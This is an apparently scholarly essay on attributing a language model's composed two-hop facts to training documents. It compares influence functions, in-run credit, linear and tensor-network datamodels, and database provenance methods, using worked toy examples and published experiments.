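*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrates this problem with an invented memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The researcher wants to know how fast the quality of the stored information declines, but measures the proportion of correct responses, which may not rise in a straight line with quality. This proportion falls faster in one condition. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the proportion correct to quality. The difference in forgetting remained with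 two of them, vanished with the third and reversed with the fourth.

Loftus argued that if we know only that the measured score rises whenever the underlying quantity does, we can interpret only crossover interactions, where the order of the scores under one factor depends on the other factor. He included cases where the two lines on a graph touch without crossing, so a factor has an effect in one condition but none in the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call crossover interactions "nonremovable" and the rest "removable".

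In the idealised cases of A and B and of the two Curie articles, the interaction is nonremovable because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can change its size but not its sign. Let f be any such rescaling. The interaction for A and B becomes f(1) − f(0) − f(0) + f(0) = f(1) − f(0), which is always positive. For the two articles, it becomes f(0) − f(1), which is always negative.

The interaction in the table of probabilities is removable, because each document helps whether or not the other is present. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a simple check: an experiment with two factors has three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and the smallest is always uninterpretable. Here A's average effect is 0.10 and B's is 0.09. The interaction is 0.12, which is halved to make it comparable with these averages,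 so it is the smallest at 0.06.

Geneticists make a similar distinction for interactions between mutations, which they call epistasis. Suppose one mutation doubles an organism's number of offspring, another triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. The mutations interact on the scale of offspring number but not on the scale of its logarithm. In magnitude epistasis, a mutation's effect changes only in size from one genetic background to another, and a suitable scale can remove the interaction for a pair of mutations. In sign epistasis, a mutation that helps in one background does harm in another, and no order-preserving scale can remove the interaction.

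Training documents could interact in this stronger way too. Without document B, a model that learns the name Mira Osk from document A might guess a city where such names are common, which would lower the probability of "Tavik" from 0.01 to 0.005. With B, the same name leads to the right city, so A would raise the probability instead. The interaction would therefore be positive on every order-preserving scale.

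In practice, it is hard to show that A alone has exactly no effect, because a trained model gives almost every answer some small probability and results vary between runs. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is negligible in probability but large in log probability. Scoring answers as right or wrong does not avoid this problem, because it gives different probabilities the same score and so does not preserve their order.

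### Choosing a scale for the question

Probability is the natural scale for counting outcomes. If 10,000 people ask about the designer's birthplace once each, about 100 get the right answer from a model trained on neither document, 500 from one trained on A alone, 400 from one trained on B alone, and 2,000 from one trained on both. A developer who pays per correct answer should care about the 1,200 extra answers that the separate effects don't explain.

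Log probability suits questions about successive steps because the probabilities of those steps multiply. The usual training loss for language models is also on this scale, since it is the negative log probability of the text. Attribution methods that use the loss therefore measure interactions in log probability unless they convert the results.

Log odds suit evidence that builds up gradually. In the coin example, each head multiplied the odds of a biased coin by 1.4, so in log odds each flip adds a fixed amount and the flips don't interact. On the probability scale they do interact, because a flip changes the probability less once the conclusion is nearly certain.

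Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, show how much the choice of scale can matter for training data. They consider a classifier whose confidence follows an S-shaped curve as the number of relevant training examples grows. For illustration, suppose there are ten such examples and the log odds equal the number present minus 5. Removing one example lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.982, a loss of 0.011. Removing all ten lowers it to 0.007, a loss almost nine times the sum of ten single losses. Each removal lowers the log odds by 1, and removing all ten lowers them by 10. For the extreme case where the curve is a sudden jump, Saunshi and colleagues prove that a group's effect on the probability can exceed the sum of the single effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

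Saunshi and colleagues use this to help explain an earlier success of linear datamodels. A datamodel is fitted to many retraining runs and predicts v(S) from which documents were included. A linear one gives each document a fixed score. Their developers had fitted them to a quantity similar to log odds, on which group effects were roughly additive. Saunshi and colleagues tested 1,000 examples on such a scale and estimated that for almost half of them, interactions accounted for less than a tenth of the function's average squared size. The fit was worse for examples on which the classifier was undecided.

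When both documents are strictly necessary, their effects are not additive on any of these scales. For example, if the probability is 0.001 with neither document, 0.001 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, the interaction is about 0.9 in probability, 6.8 in log probability and 9.1 in log odds. Reporting all four scores lets readers calculate the interaction on the scale that fits their question.

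### Too many pairs to test

A billion documents form about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs. Testing a pair by retraining requires four models, trained on the full data, without the first document, without the second, and without both. Other pairs can share the first three models, but the fourth serves only this pair. Even if each training run took one second, training the fourth model for every pair, one after another, would take about 16 billion years. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> trios.

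Noise further increases the number of runs needed. A single effect is the difference between two average scores, while an interaction combines four. If the noise in each run is independent and equally large, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes four times as many runs.

Training on random subsets uses each run more efficiently, because one model provides evidence about many pairs. According to Saunshi and colleagues, the original work on datamodels used around a million trained models. But even a million scores can't determine 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pair terms unless most of them are zero or follow a simple pattern.

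Researchers can instead test the pairs within a short list. A hundred documents form only 4,950 pairs, compared with 499,500 for a thousand. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes a sampling method that can approximate any of the interaction indices above for such a list. Dhamdhere and colleagues kept only the words in a model's input with the highest individual scores, then measured interactions among them. For training documents, this shortcut can remove the pairs that matter. Filtering by leave-one-out scores, for example, would drop all three copies of A and both copies of B, since each copy scores 0.

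## What attribution methods report for jointly needed documents

Retraining a large model with each document, or each pair, left out in turn is impractical. Influence functions instead use one trained model, other methods use the updates during one training run, and datamodels use a limited number of retrainings. All of these attribution methods will produce a number for documents A and B. For an idealised composed fact, we can calculate what each number would be if the method worked perfectly and compare it with the known values of v.

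Influence functions deal in small changes, so they need a score that is also defined for half-learned facts. Let a be the strength with which a model has learned the first hop, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, and let b be the same for the second hop. Document A determines a and document B determines b. The toy score is

f = ab.

When a and b are 0 or 1, f has the same four values as the original table. If a model has half learned both hops, so that a and b are both ½, f is ¼.

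### Influence functions on the toy score

An influence function has two steps. It estimates how the parameters would shift if training gave a document slightly less weight, and then how that shift would change the score. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the estimate for removing a group of documents from a collection of N as

∇f · δ, with δ = (1/N) Σ H<sup>−1</sup>∇ℓ<sub>i</sub>.

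Here ∇ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the training loss on document i, H is the curvature of the average training loss over all N documents, and δ is the estimated shift in the parameters. The gradient ∇f converts this shift into a change in the score. Both steps extrapolate linearly from a tiny change in the document's weight to its complete removal.

In the toy score, a and b are the parameters. We assume in the method's favor that the first step is exact, so removing A lowers a from 1 to 0 and leaves b unchanged. At a = b = 1, the slope of f is b = 1 with respect to a and a = 1 with respect to b, so the influence function credits each document with 1. Both credits are correct when we remove only one document, as in the but-for test. But adding them predicts that removing both documents lowers the score by 2, when it actually lowers it by 1.

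The missing part is easy to find. If a falls by x and b falls by y, the score becomes

(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x − y + xy.

The influence function includes the terms −x and −y but omits xy, which equals 1 when both documents are removed. Adding this pairwise term gives the correct loss of 1.

For three hops, with f = abc, the same expansion has three single terms, three pairwise terms and one three-way term. If it stops at pairs, the predicted loss is 3 − 3 = 0, which would mean the model could still answer without any of the three documents. The table shows the predicted loss from removing every document when the expansion stops early.

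| Hops | Single terms only | Up to pairs | Up to trios | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 1 |

A negative loss means the estimate predicts a better answer without the documents. With five hops, the pairwise correction makes the estimate less accurate.

These errors come from the size of the change. If each of the three strengths falls by only a tenth, the score drops to 0.9³, or 0.729. The true loss is 0.271. The single terms alone give an estimate of 0.3, and adding the pairwise terms brings it to 0.27. So an influence function can be accurate for slight reweighting but badly wrong about the effect of removing several documents at once.

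Redundant documents cause the opposite error. Suppose two copies of A have strengths s and t, and the first hop has strength a = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t). When s = t = 1, lowering either one slightly has no effect, so both copies get an influence of 0. Including the pairwise term gives the correct prediction that removing both copies destroys the answer. With three copies, the pairwise terms are also 0, and the loss appears only in the three-way term.

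Scoring by log probability removes the interaction, since log(ab) = log a + log b, but it moves the error into the single effects because the logarithm is not linear. If removing A lowers a from 1 to 0.2, the log probability falls by 1.61, while a linear estimate gives a fall of 0.8. If removing B does the same to b, removing both documents lowers the log probability by 3.22, while the linear estimate is 1.6. The estimated probability is then about 0.20, and the true one is 0.04.

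### Pairwise corrections in practice

Heo and colleagues add a pairwise term of this kind to the standard estimate. They keep the same parameter shift δ but use the score's curvature, H<sub>f</sub>, as well as its slope, which adds ½ δ<sup>T</sup>H<sub>f</sub>δ. For the toy score, this is exactly the missing 1. The term is a sum of contributions from pairs of training examples, so it also shows which examples interact. Their score is normally a loss, where lower is better, so a positive contribution means the pair is redundant and a negative one means the two examples help each other.

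Basu, You and Feizi tried a different correction in 2020. Their correction refines the estimate of how the parameters shift but still treats the score as a linear function of the parameters. It would leave the prediction for A and B at 2, because we have already assumed the parameter shift is exact. Heo and colleagues also argue that it is less stable, since the trained parameters of a neural network need not change smoothly as the weights of the examples change. They note that Basu and colleagues found the estimator less accurate on non-linear models.

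Heo and colleagues compared the methods on six combinations of dataset and model. The tasks were image classification and numerical prediction, and the models ranged from logistic regression to a small image network, ResNet-9. They formed groups of similar training examples, removed each group in turn, retrained the model from scratch, and recorded the change in test loss. They checked whether each method ranked the groups in the same order as the measured changes.

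The new estimator had the highest rank correlation in all six settings, exceeding the standard influence function by up to 0.67. The standard influence function's correlation ranged from strong to near zero. The earlier correction was unstable, and adding it to the new estimator made little difference in some settings and made results substantially worse in others. TRAK and TracIn, which also sum individual scores, did about as well as the standard influence function.

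This is good evidence that curvature of the score matters for groups, but the groups were unlike the pairs of documents needed for a two-hop fact. Heo and colleagues chose similar examples because additive estimates are known to fail on them. In their analysis of classifiers, examples help each other when they look alike but have different labels, since such pairs sharpen the boundary between the classes. Documents A and B share only the name Osk, and neither helps until a model combines them. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the predicted effects, so it would not penalise an estimate of 2 for a true loss of 1 if the order of the groups was correct.

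In a larger experiment, Heo and colleagues used the estimator to choose training data for Llama 3.1 8B. From about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers, they picked 5 per cent for each of seven tasks, adding one example at a time and accounting for its overlap with those already chosen. The resulting models averaged 66.9 points across the tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by ordinary influence scores. Ordinary influence scores did especially badly on grade-school mathematics problems, where selecting by them gave 19 points, compared with 47 for random selection and 53 for the new method.

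These gains probably reflect less duplication, the problem the selection rule was built to fix. Choosing one example at a time is poorly suited to composed facts. With a = b = 0, adding A or B alone doesn't change the toy score, so there is no basis for choosing either one first. Each raises the score only once the other is in the set.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, replace the sum with a rule learned from retraining. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 different subsets of training examples and measured its loss on other texts. They trained a text encoder to predict which subsets would help most with a given text. The encoder ranked subsets more accurately than the gradient-based methods they tested on all four evaluation datasets.

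Their rule scores a subset as a weighted average of its members' individual scores, with positive weights that sum to 1. The rule isn't additive, because an example's weight depends on the rest of the subset, but it still cannot represent a composed fact. If adding A alone leaves the average unchanged, A's own score must equal the average, and the same is true of B. Adding both then leaves the average unchanged too, when it should rise.

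It is doubtful that influence functions find the right documents even for simple facts, though the discussion so far has assumed they do. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They looked only at facts that the full model had learned and the other had not, and ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the true statement than a false alternative. In one collection of texts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, and in Wikipedia at most 26 per cent did.

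Sindlinger and colleagues assume that each fact comes from specific examples, but they acknowledge that this is an idealisation and that no filter fully isolates a fact that a model composed from others. Even for facts that the text supported well, filtering lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, from starting values of about 19 and 21 per cent.

Their scoring would also have counted documents A and B as misses, because it requires one sentence to mention both the subject of the question, the Halden Bridge, and the answer, Tavik. A mentions only the bridge and B only the city. For one method on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned just one of the two required entities. Most of these were probably not missing hops, but the scoring doesn't separate out any that were.

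### Credit that depends on the order of learning

Another family of methods, which includes TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020), follows the training run itself. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* notes that the ideal form of TracIn adds up the same gradient dot products as the simplest version of In-Run Data Shapley.

For the toy score, a small increase da in the strength of the first hop raises f by b × da. A small increase db in the second raises it by a × db. The credits over the whole run are therefore

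credit of A = ∫ b da, credit of B = ∫ a db.

The attributions always add up to the final score of 1, so nothing is counted twice. But how they divide it depends on the route from a = b = 0 to a = b = 1.

| How the model learns the hops | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A completely, then B | 0 | 1 |
| ten small steps each, alternating, A first | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| both at the same rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
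| B completely, then A | 1 | 0 |

When the model learns A first, b is still 0, so nothing it learns from A raises the score. It then learns B with the hop from A already learned, so any progress on B raises the score. The document learned last therefore gets all the credit, although v is the same in every row and the model could not answer if either document were removed.

If both strengths rise at the same rate, the path is a straight line and each document gets half the credit. With k hops, a straight path gives each document ∫₀¹ s<sup>k−1</sup> ds = 1/k. This is the Shapley value, since it is the area under the marginal curve. Alternating small steps between the documents approximates the straight path. Repeated passes through the data in mixed order should therefore make the split depend less on order, while training on each document only once may give a split near one of the extremes.

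The rule reverses when the documents are copies of the same hop. If the model already knows the second hop and then reads two copies of A, the earlier copy raises the score to 1 and the later one adds nothing, so the earlier copy gets the credit.

These credits are defensible as a record of what happened. In the first row, the score rose while the model was learning from B, which no retraining experiment would reveal. Someone monitoring a particular run may want to know this, but they would be wrong to conclude from the 0 for A that the model didn't need A.

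Order also affects how these methods treat data that teaches general skills. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports that general text makes a relatively large contribution early in training, regardless of the later task, and that text close to the task dominates afterwards. Early general text gets that credit for making all text easier to predict. The toy score suggests that it gets none for making later documents useful. If c is the strength of the skill of combining hops and f = abc, the data that teaches this skill gets a credit of 0 for the composed answer when the model learns the skill before either hop.

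### Linear datamodels

A linear datamodel gives each document one fixed coefficient, fitted to the results of training on many random subsets of the data. It can't match v exactly for a composed fact, but it may come close on average. How close it comes depends on the size of the subsets.

Suppose that k documents are jointly needed and that each random subset includes each of them independently with probability p. Under independence, the best coefficient for document A is the average score of the subsets with A minus the average score of those without it. A subset with A gives the answer if it also contains the other k − 1 documents, which has probability p<sup>k−1</sup>. A subset without A never does. The coefficient is therefore

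p<sup>k−1</sup>,

or the height of the marginal curve at t = p.

Next, we need the share of the variation in the scores that the fit explains. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Each document contributes the square of its coefficient times this variance, so the k documents together contribute k p<sup>2k−2</sup> × p(1 − p). The answer itself appears with probability p<sup>k</sup>, so its variance is p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p<sup>k</sup>). Dividing one by the other gives

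k p<sup>k−1</sup>(1 − p)/(1 − p<sup>k</sup>).

| Jointly needed documents | Coefficient at p = 0.5 | Explained at p = 0.1 | Explained at p = 0.5 | Explained at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.7% | 43% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.05% | 16% | 80% |

When each of two documents is included in training with probability 0.5, a linear model explains two thirds of the variance in a score that comes entirely from their interaction. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that documents act separately.

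The right-hand column is the most misleading. With two documents and p = 0.9, the best constant is −0.81 and each coefficient is 0.9. The fit predicts 0.99 with both documents and 0.09 with one, which is nearly right. It predicts −0.81 with neither, but only 1 per cent of the subsets lack both, so this error hardly affects the average. The fit would therefore predict a loss of 1.8 from removing both documents.

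Datamodels can also miss jointly needed documents because their coefficients are small. Datamodels were originally fitted with the lasso, a form of regression. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the lasso shrinks every coefficient by the same amount and sets any that are too small to 0. At p = 0.5, a document that states a fact by itself has a coefficient of 1, but each of five jointly needed documents has a coefficient of only 0.0625. A penalty that keeps the single document's coefficient above 0 can therefore set the coefficients of all five jointly needed documents to 0.

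### Why linear fits often work

Saunshi and colleagues also give an exact expression for what a linear datamodel misses. To apply it to A and B, replace each z with a variable u that has mean 0 and variance 1, so that z = p + su, where s² = p(1 − p). Then

z<sub>A</sub>z<sub>B</sub> = p² + ps u<sub>A</sub> + ps u<sub>B</sub> + s² u<sub>A</sub>u<sub>B</sub>.

The four parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of the score is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. The best linear model reproduces every part except the last, so its average squared error is s⁴, which is 1/16 at p = 0.5. The total variance is 3/16, so one third is again unexplained. Saunshi and colleagues proved that, for any score, the error of the best linear fit is the sum of the squared coefficients of all products of two or more documents.

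The success of linear datamodels therefore depends on those coefficients, which Saunshi and colleagues analyze using noise stability. This is the average product of the scores from two random training subsets that overlap more than chance would produce, taken over many such pairs. If ρ measures the extra overlap, from 0 for independent subsets to 1 for identical ones, a product of i documents contributes its squared coefficient times ρ<sup>i</sup>. The contributions of products with many documents therefore shrink quickly as ρ falls. If the average stays near its maximum even when ρ is small, the coefficients of those products must be small.

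They argue that high stability should be expected with plenty of data, because two overlapping subsets share a core, and adding different random examples to that core shouldn't change a model's behaviour much. In their experiments with image classifiers, about 44 per cent of 1,000 test images had a stability above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

The argument does not apply to a fact that needs two particular documents. The model's answer changes completely depending on whether the random part of the subset contains A and B. The stability of the composed answer is only about 0.28 at p = 0.5 and an overlap of ρ = 0.05, which Saunshi and colleagues also used.

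Stability is high again when each hop has many copies, but only because the score almost never changes. With 30 interchangeable wordings of each hop and p = 0.5, a random subset lacks every wording of some hop about twice in a billion draws. The score is therefore almost always 1, and a model that always predicts 1 has almost no error. Yet removing all 30 wordings of one hop destroys the answer. The measure of fit that Saunshi and colleagues use does not reveal this problem, because it divides the error by the average squared score instead of the variance, so any nearly constant score looks linear.

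Saunshi and colleagues can still use stability to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one. They measure stability at several values of ρ and fit a curve to the results. The number of training runs depends on the precision required, not on the number of documents. For an answer that may be composed from several documents, this could show with relatively little compute that fixed scores leave out a lot, but it would not show which documents interact.

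### Datamodels that multiply

A linear datamodel can be extended with terms for pairs, trios and larger groups of documents, but the number of terms grows very quickly. In the more compact tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues, the score is a sum of products in which each document, or group of documents, has its own factor. A factor has one value if the document is present and another if it is absent. The rank of v is the smallest number of products that reproduces it exactly.

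Rank can stay small when the number of interaction terms is enormous. A composed fact with one document per hop is a single product and has rank 1, however many hops it needs. With three copies of A and two of B, let m<sub>A</sub> be 1 if every copy of A is missing and 0 otherwise, and define m<sub>B</sub> likewise. Then

v = (1 − m<sub>A</sub>)(1 − m<sub>B</sub>) = 1 − m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub> + m<sub>A</sub>m<sub>B</sub>.

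Since m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> are products of factors 1 − z, this is a sum of four products, whereas the Möbius expansion has 21 terms. The rank is still 4 with 30 wordings of each hop. Heidari and colleagues prove that each hop with more than one copy doubles the rank, and that copies beyond the second don't change it.

One version of their model, the tensor train, arranges the documents in a line and passes a short list of numbers from each to the next. If all copies of a hop are adjacent, two numbers are enough. In effect, they record whether the documents so far include a copy of every earlier hop, and whether they include a copy of the current one. If the copies are scattered, the list has to be longer, so the order matters. The other version, CP, uses the sum of products directly and doesn't depend on order.

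### The 24-group experiment

The arithmetic task mentioned earlier tests these models on data with known hops. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers to follow chains of additions on a circle of 31 numbers, with a special symbol for each addition. For example, a chain could go from 2 to 6 by adding 4, then to 13 by adding 7. Training examples taught the required symbols separately, and the test combined them. In each of the ten test sequences, two of the three steps depended on removable data, and three interchangeable groups of examples taught each of those two steps. The model wrote out the intermediate numbers, so the task resembles a chain of thought more than silent composition.

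Each random subset included each of the 24 groups with probability ½. The researchers used up to 1,024 subsets, about 0.006 per cent of the possible ones, to fit and tune the datamodels, and 256 others to test them. The score was the log probability of the correct final number. The table gives the squared error relative to the variance, where 0 is perfect, with two different numbers of observed subsets. Its last column gives the typical error in predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach one step.

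| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.67 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and trios | 0.51 | 0.34 | 3.87 |
| Kernel regression | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.10 |
| CP | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely helps the linear model, which suggests that the problem is the model's form rather than a lack of data. The idealised formula supports this, since for two hops with three copies each at p = 0.5, the best linear fit leaves 60 per cent of the variance unexplained. This is close to the measured 67 per cent, even though the experiment scored log probabilities and corrected for the number of groups in a subset. The CP and tensor train models did better with 512 subsets than any of the others did with 1,024.

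Low overall error does not guarantee accurate predictions for joint removal. Adding trios halves the linear model's ordinary error but makes its predictions for joint removal worse. Only one random subset in eight lacks all three copies of a given step, and the full collection minus exactly those three groups is quite unlike a typical subset. Even the tensor train's error of 1.40 in log probability means that its predicted probability is off by a factor of about four.

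The linear model also overstates the effect of removing one group. In the idealised case its coefficient for each copy is 7/32, so it predicts a loss of about 0.22 from removing one copy, when the true loss is 0, and about 0.66 from removing all three, when the true loss is 1. In the experiment, its error for single removals was about twice that of a model whose only input was the number of groups present.

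Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the models could find groups that are needed together. In a version with 12 groups and three required steps, a useful trio has one group for each step. Only 8 of the 220 possible trios are useful, so a random ranking would score about 0.04 in average precision. After 160 new training runs, the tensor train scored 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the model with pairs and trios and 0.06 for the linear model. With 48 or 64 runs, the model with pairs and trios scored highest. The researchers also gave the tensor train some help by using their knowledge of which groups taught which step to propose orders for the line.

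A correct datamodel is much less useful when reduced to one score per group. With two hops and two copies of each, all four documents have a Shapley value of ¼, so every pair sums to ½, yet only four of the six pairs produce the answer. The linear datamodeling score, a standard test of attribution methods, ranks subsets by such sums. Because the sums here are all equal, the score cannot be calculated even for perfect Shapley values. On an eight-group version of the task, the kernel regression's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true results, compared with 0.39 for sums of the Shapley values from the same model.

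### Beyond arithmetic

The closest test to factual recall used Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Heidari and colleagues took five associations, each between a sport and a kind of music, and made ten removable groups of documents, one for each sport and one for each kind of music. They fine-tuned the whole model 96 times on different selections of these groups, plus 80 fixed documents, and used the datamodels to predict the results of selections that had not been used to fit them.

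A linear datamodel explained 58 per cent of the variance, one with all pairs 57 per cent, and a single CP model 67 per cent. Averaging several CP models raised this to 73 per cent. The improvement is much smaller than in the arithmetic task, and a single CP model's result varied considerably with the selections it learned from. The linear model's 58 per cent does not show that the groups acted mostly alone, since a linear model can explain 67 per cent of the variance even when a pair acts perfectly jointly. Both the CP model and a variant with pairs identified four of the five pairs that the researchers expected to interact most.

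The tensor train's advantage sometimes disappears in other settings. On a news classification task, simpler models with a limited number of interactions, or kernel regression, did better on average across different numbers of training runs. Identifying the best combination also requires less information than knowing the score of every combination. When the aim was to choose three groups that together taught the required steps, simpler models succeeded for all ten arithmetic sequences after 1,024 runs, while the tensor train succeeded for eight.

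The main limit is the number of groups. The experiments that trained or fine-tuned language models used between 8 and 24 groups. A test with 500 items involved no training, since it only chose worked examples for a fixed model's prompt. Low rank reduces the number of quantities to estimate, but estimating them still requires retraining the model hundreds of times.

Splitting 3.2 billion documents into 24 groups would put more than 130 million in each. If A and B land in the same group, that group is sufficient by itself, and the datamodel can't detect their interaction. If every group contains a copy of both hops, any single group is enough and removing one changes nothing. Dividing the data so that the interaction shows up requires some idea of which documents state which hop, which is what the attribution was meant to find out.

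## Naming sets of documents instead of one

Database researchers faced the problem of composed answers long before large language models existed. When a database answers a question by joining rows from two tables, no single row contains the answer. Researchers therefore record which rows together were enough to produce it, often as a formula, and call this record the answer's provenance.

### A formula in place of a source

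Suppose someone enters the five documents from the earlier example into a database. The designer table has three rows, A1, A2 and A3, which all give Mira Osk as the designer of the Halden Bridge. The birthplace table has two rows, B1 and B2, which both give Tavik as her birthplace. A query asks for the birthplace of each structure's designer. The database pairs each designer row with each birthplace row for the same person, gets the same result six times and merges the copies into one row that lists the Halden Bridge and Tavik.

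In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011), a plus sign stands for alternative use of data and a product for joint use. The provenance of the new row is therefore

(A1 + A2 + A3)(B1 + B2).

Any document in the first bracket will do, and so will any in the second, but the answer takes one from each. Multiplying out the brackets gives

A1B1 + A1B2 + A2B1 + A2B2 + A3B1 + A3B2.

These products are the six minimal sufficient sets, the smallest groups of documents that are enough for the answer.

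To find out what happens when documents are missing, we replace each present document with 1 and each missing one with 0. With only A1, A2 and B1, the formula gives 2 × 1 = 2, because there are two ways to reach the answer. With no copy of B, it gives 0. If we count every result above 0 as 1, we get v. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes an operator that does this. Expanding v into interactions took 21 terms for the same documents, because the expansion had to correct for answers reached in several ways. The provenance formula keeps the multiple counts, so it needs only six terms.

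An early form of provenance, called lineage, lists every row that contributed, which here means all five documents. The list doesn't show which combinations of rows would be enough to produce the result, as an example in *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates. A query for travel agencies with boat tours returns BayTours, which has two such tours. The lineage contains the agency's row and both tours, although the agency's row and either tour would be enough. Why-provenance records each of these two pairs separately.

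The formula also shows which documents can't combine. The worked example in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* has the provenance t1·t5 + t2·t6 + t4·t5, where each t is a row. Rows t1 and t6 never combine. Likewise, suppose A1, A2 and B1 use the name Mira Osk, A3 and B2 use her married name, Mira Lund, and nothing connects the names. The formula is then A1B1 + A2B1 + A3B2. Without A3 and B1, the answer can't be derived, even though A1 and A2 still state who designed the bridge and B2 still states where she was born.

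A formula can even record that one source was used twice. Suppose an obituary, D, states both hops and so supplies a row to each table. If A also supplies a row to the first table and B a row to the second, the provenance is (A + D)(B + D) = AB + AD + BD + D². The last term shows that the obituary can supply both hops by itself, so AD and BD are sufficient but not minimal. Cheney and colleagues give a similar case, t1² + t1·t3, and note that one can derive why-provenance from such a formula but can't always recover the formula from why-provenance.

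### Where a word came from and why an answer appears

A search of the five documents for "Tavik" finds B1 and B2. In one sense these are the right sources, because the database copied the word from the birthplace column of those two rows. This is where-provenance, which traces a value in the answer to the cells it came from. Why-provenance instead gives the sets of rows that are enough to produce the whole answer. Buneman and colleagues introduced the distinction in *Why and Where*.

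| Part of the answer | Where-provenance | Why-provenance |
|---|---|---|
| the words "Halden Bridge" | A1, A2, A3 | |
| the word "Tavik" | B1, B2 | |
| the row that connects them | none | six pairs of an A and a B |

The join created the connection between the words, so only the words themselves have a place of origin. Cheney and colleagues prove that where-provenance always lies within why-provenance, meaning that if the database copied a value from a cell, the row containing that cell belongs to one of the sufficient sets. The reverse does not hold, because a row may be necessary without supplying any words of the answer. If the query returned only the city, the A documents would be necessary but supply none of the answer's words.

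The distinction helps explain why two people can disagree about the source of "Tavik" without either being wrong. The model could have learned the city's name from B1 or B2, but neither mentions the bridge, so a reader can't confirm the composed fact from them alone. An attribution method that searches for text resembling the answer is closer to where-provenance and will tend to miss the A documents.

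### Causes and shares among rows

A query can have far more sufficient sets than a person would want to read. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) queried a film database for the genres of all films by directors named Burton. They expected Tim Burton's fantasy and horror films, but the answer also included "Music" and "Musical". Together, these two genres had a lineage of 137 rows.

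To rank the rows, they adapted Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + m), where m is the smallest number of other rows whose removal makes the answer depend on the row in question. The user first decides which rows count as possible causes and treats the rest as fixed.

The results for "Musical" revealed an ambiguous query. It had matched three directors, Tim, David and Humphrey Burton, who had made one, two and three musicals. The provenance is therefore

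Tim × (1 film) + David × (2 films) + Humphrey × (3 films),

where each bracket is a sum of that number of alternatives. Tim's only musical, *Sweeney Todd*, has a responsibility of ⅓, because the answer depends on it once someone removes the other two directors. All three directors also score ⅓. Humphrey's *Candide* scores only ⅕, since someone would have to remove Tim, David and Humphrey's two other musicals first. The ranking puts the directors' names near the top, where a user can see the misunderstanding.

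Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, treat the rows as players and use the Shapley value instead. They show that an earlier measure, the "causal effect", is the same as the Banzhaf value. For the five documents, the database versions of responsibility and the Shapley value give the same figures as before. Livshits and colleagues prefer the Shapley value for its axioms and wide use, but acknowledge that nobody has yet established which measure is right for rows.

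These numbers can be hard to compute even when the query is known. Meliou and colleagues prove that, for the common queries that join tables and select rows, an ordinary database query can find all the causes of an answer. Computing responsibility is harder. If no table occurs twice in the query, the query's form determines whether there is a fast method or the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

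Livshits and colleagues show that the boundary between easy and hard queries is different for the Shapley value. Exact values are quick to compute for any join of two tables. The smallest hard case joins three tables in a chain, where one unknown links the first table to the second and another links the second to the third. The question about the river that runs through the birthplace of the bridge's designer has this form, because both the designer and the city are unknown. Responsibilities for this question can still be computed quickly.

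The difficulty arises only when there are many routes to the same answer, for example if a bridge had dozens of designers who had each lived in several cities on the river. With one designer and one birthplace, the provenance is a product of three brackets, and the Shapley values are easy to calculate however many copies each hop has. Livshits and colleagues also show that random sampling gives good approximations in the hard cases. Sampling suits databases because each sample only requires rerunning the query, whereas a language model would need another training run for each sample.

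### Making a model lose a composed fact

The product (A1 + A2 + A3)(B1 + B2) is 0 if either bracket is 0, so removing every document for one hop is enough to make a model lose the composed fact. Removing the birthplace takes fewer deletions, two documents instead of three. But if Osk also designed an old mill, those deletions would also leave the model unable to answer where the mill's designer was born. Removing the three A documents affects only questions about the bridge.

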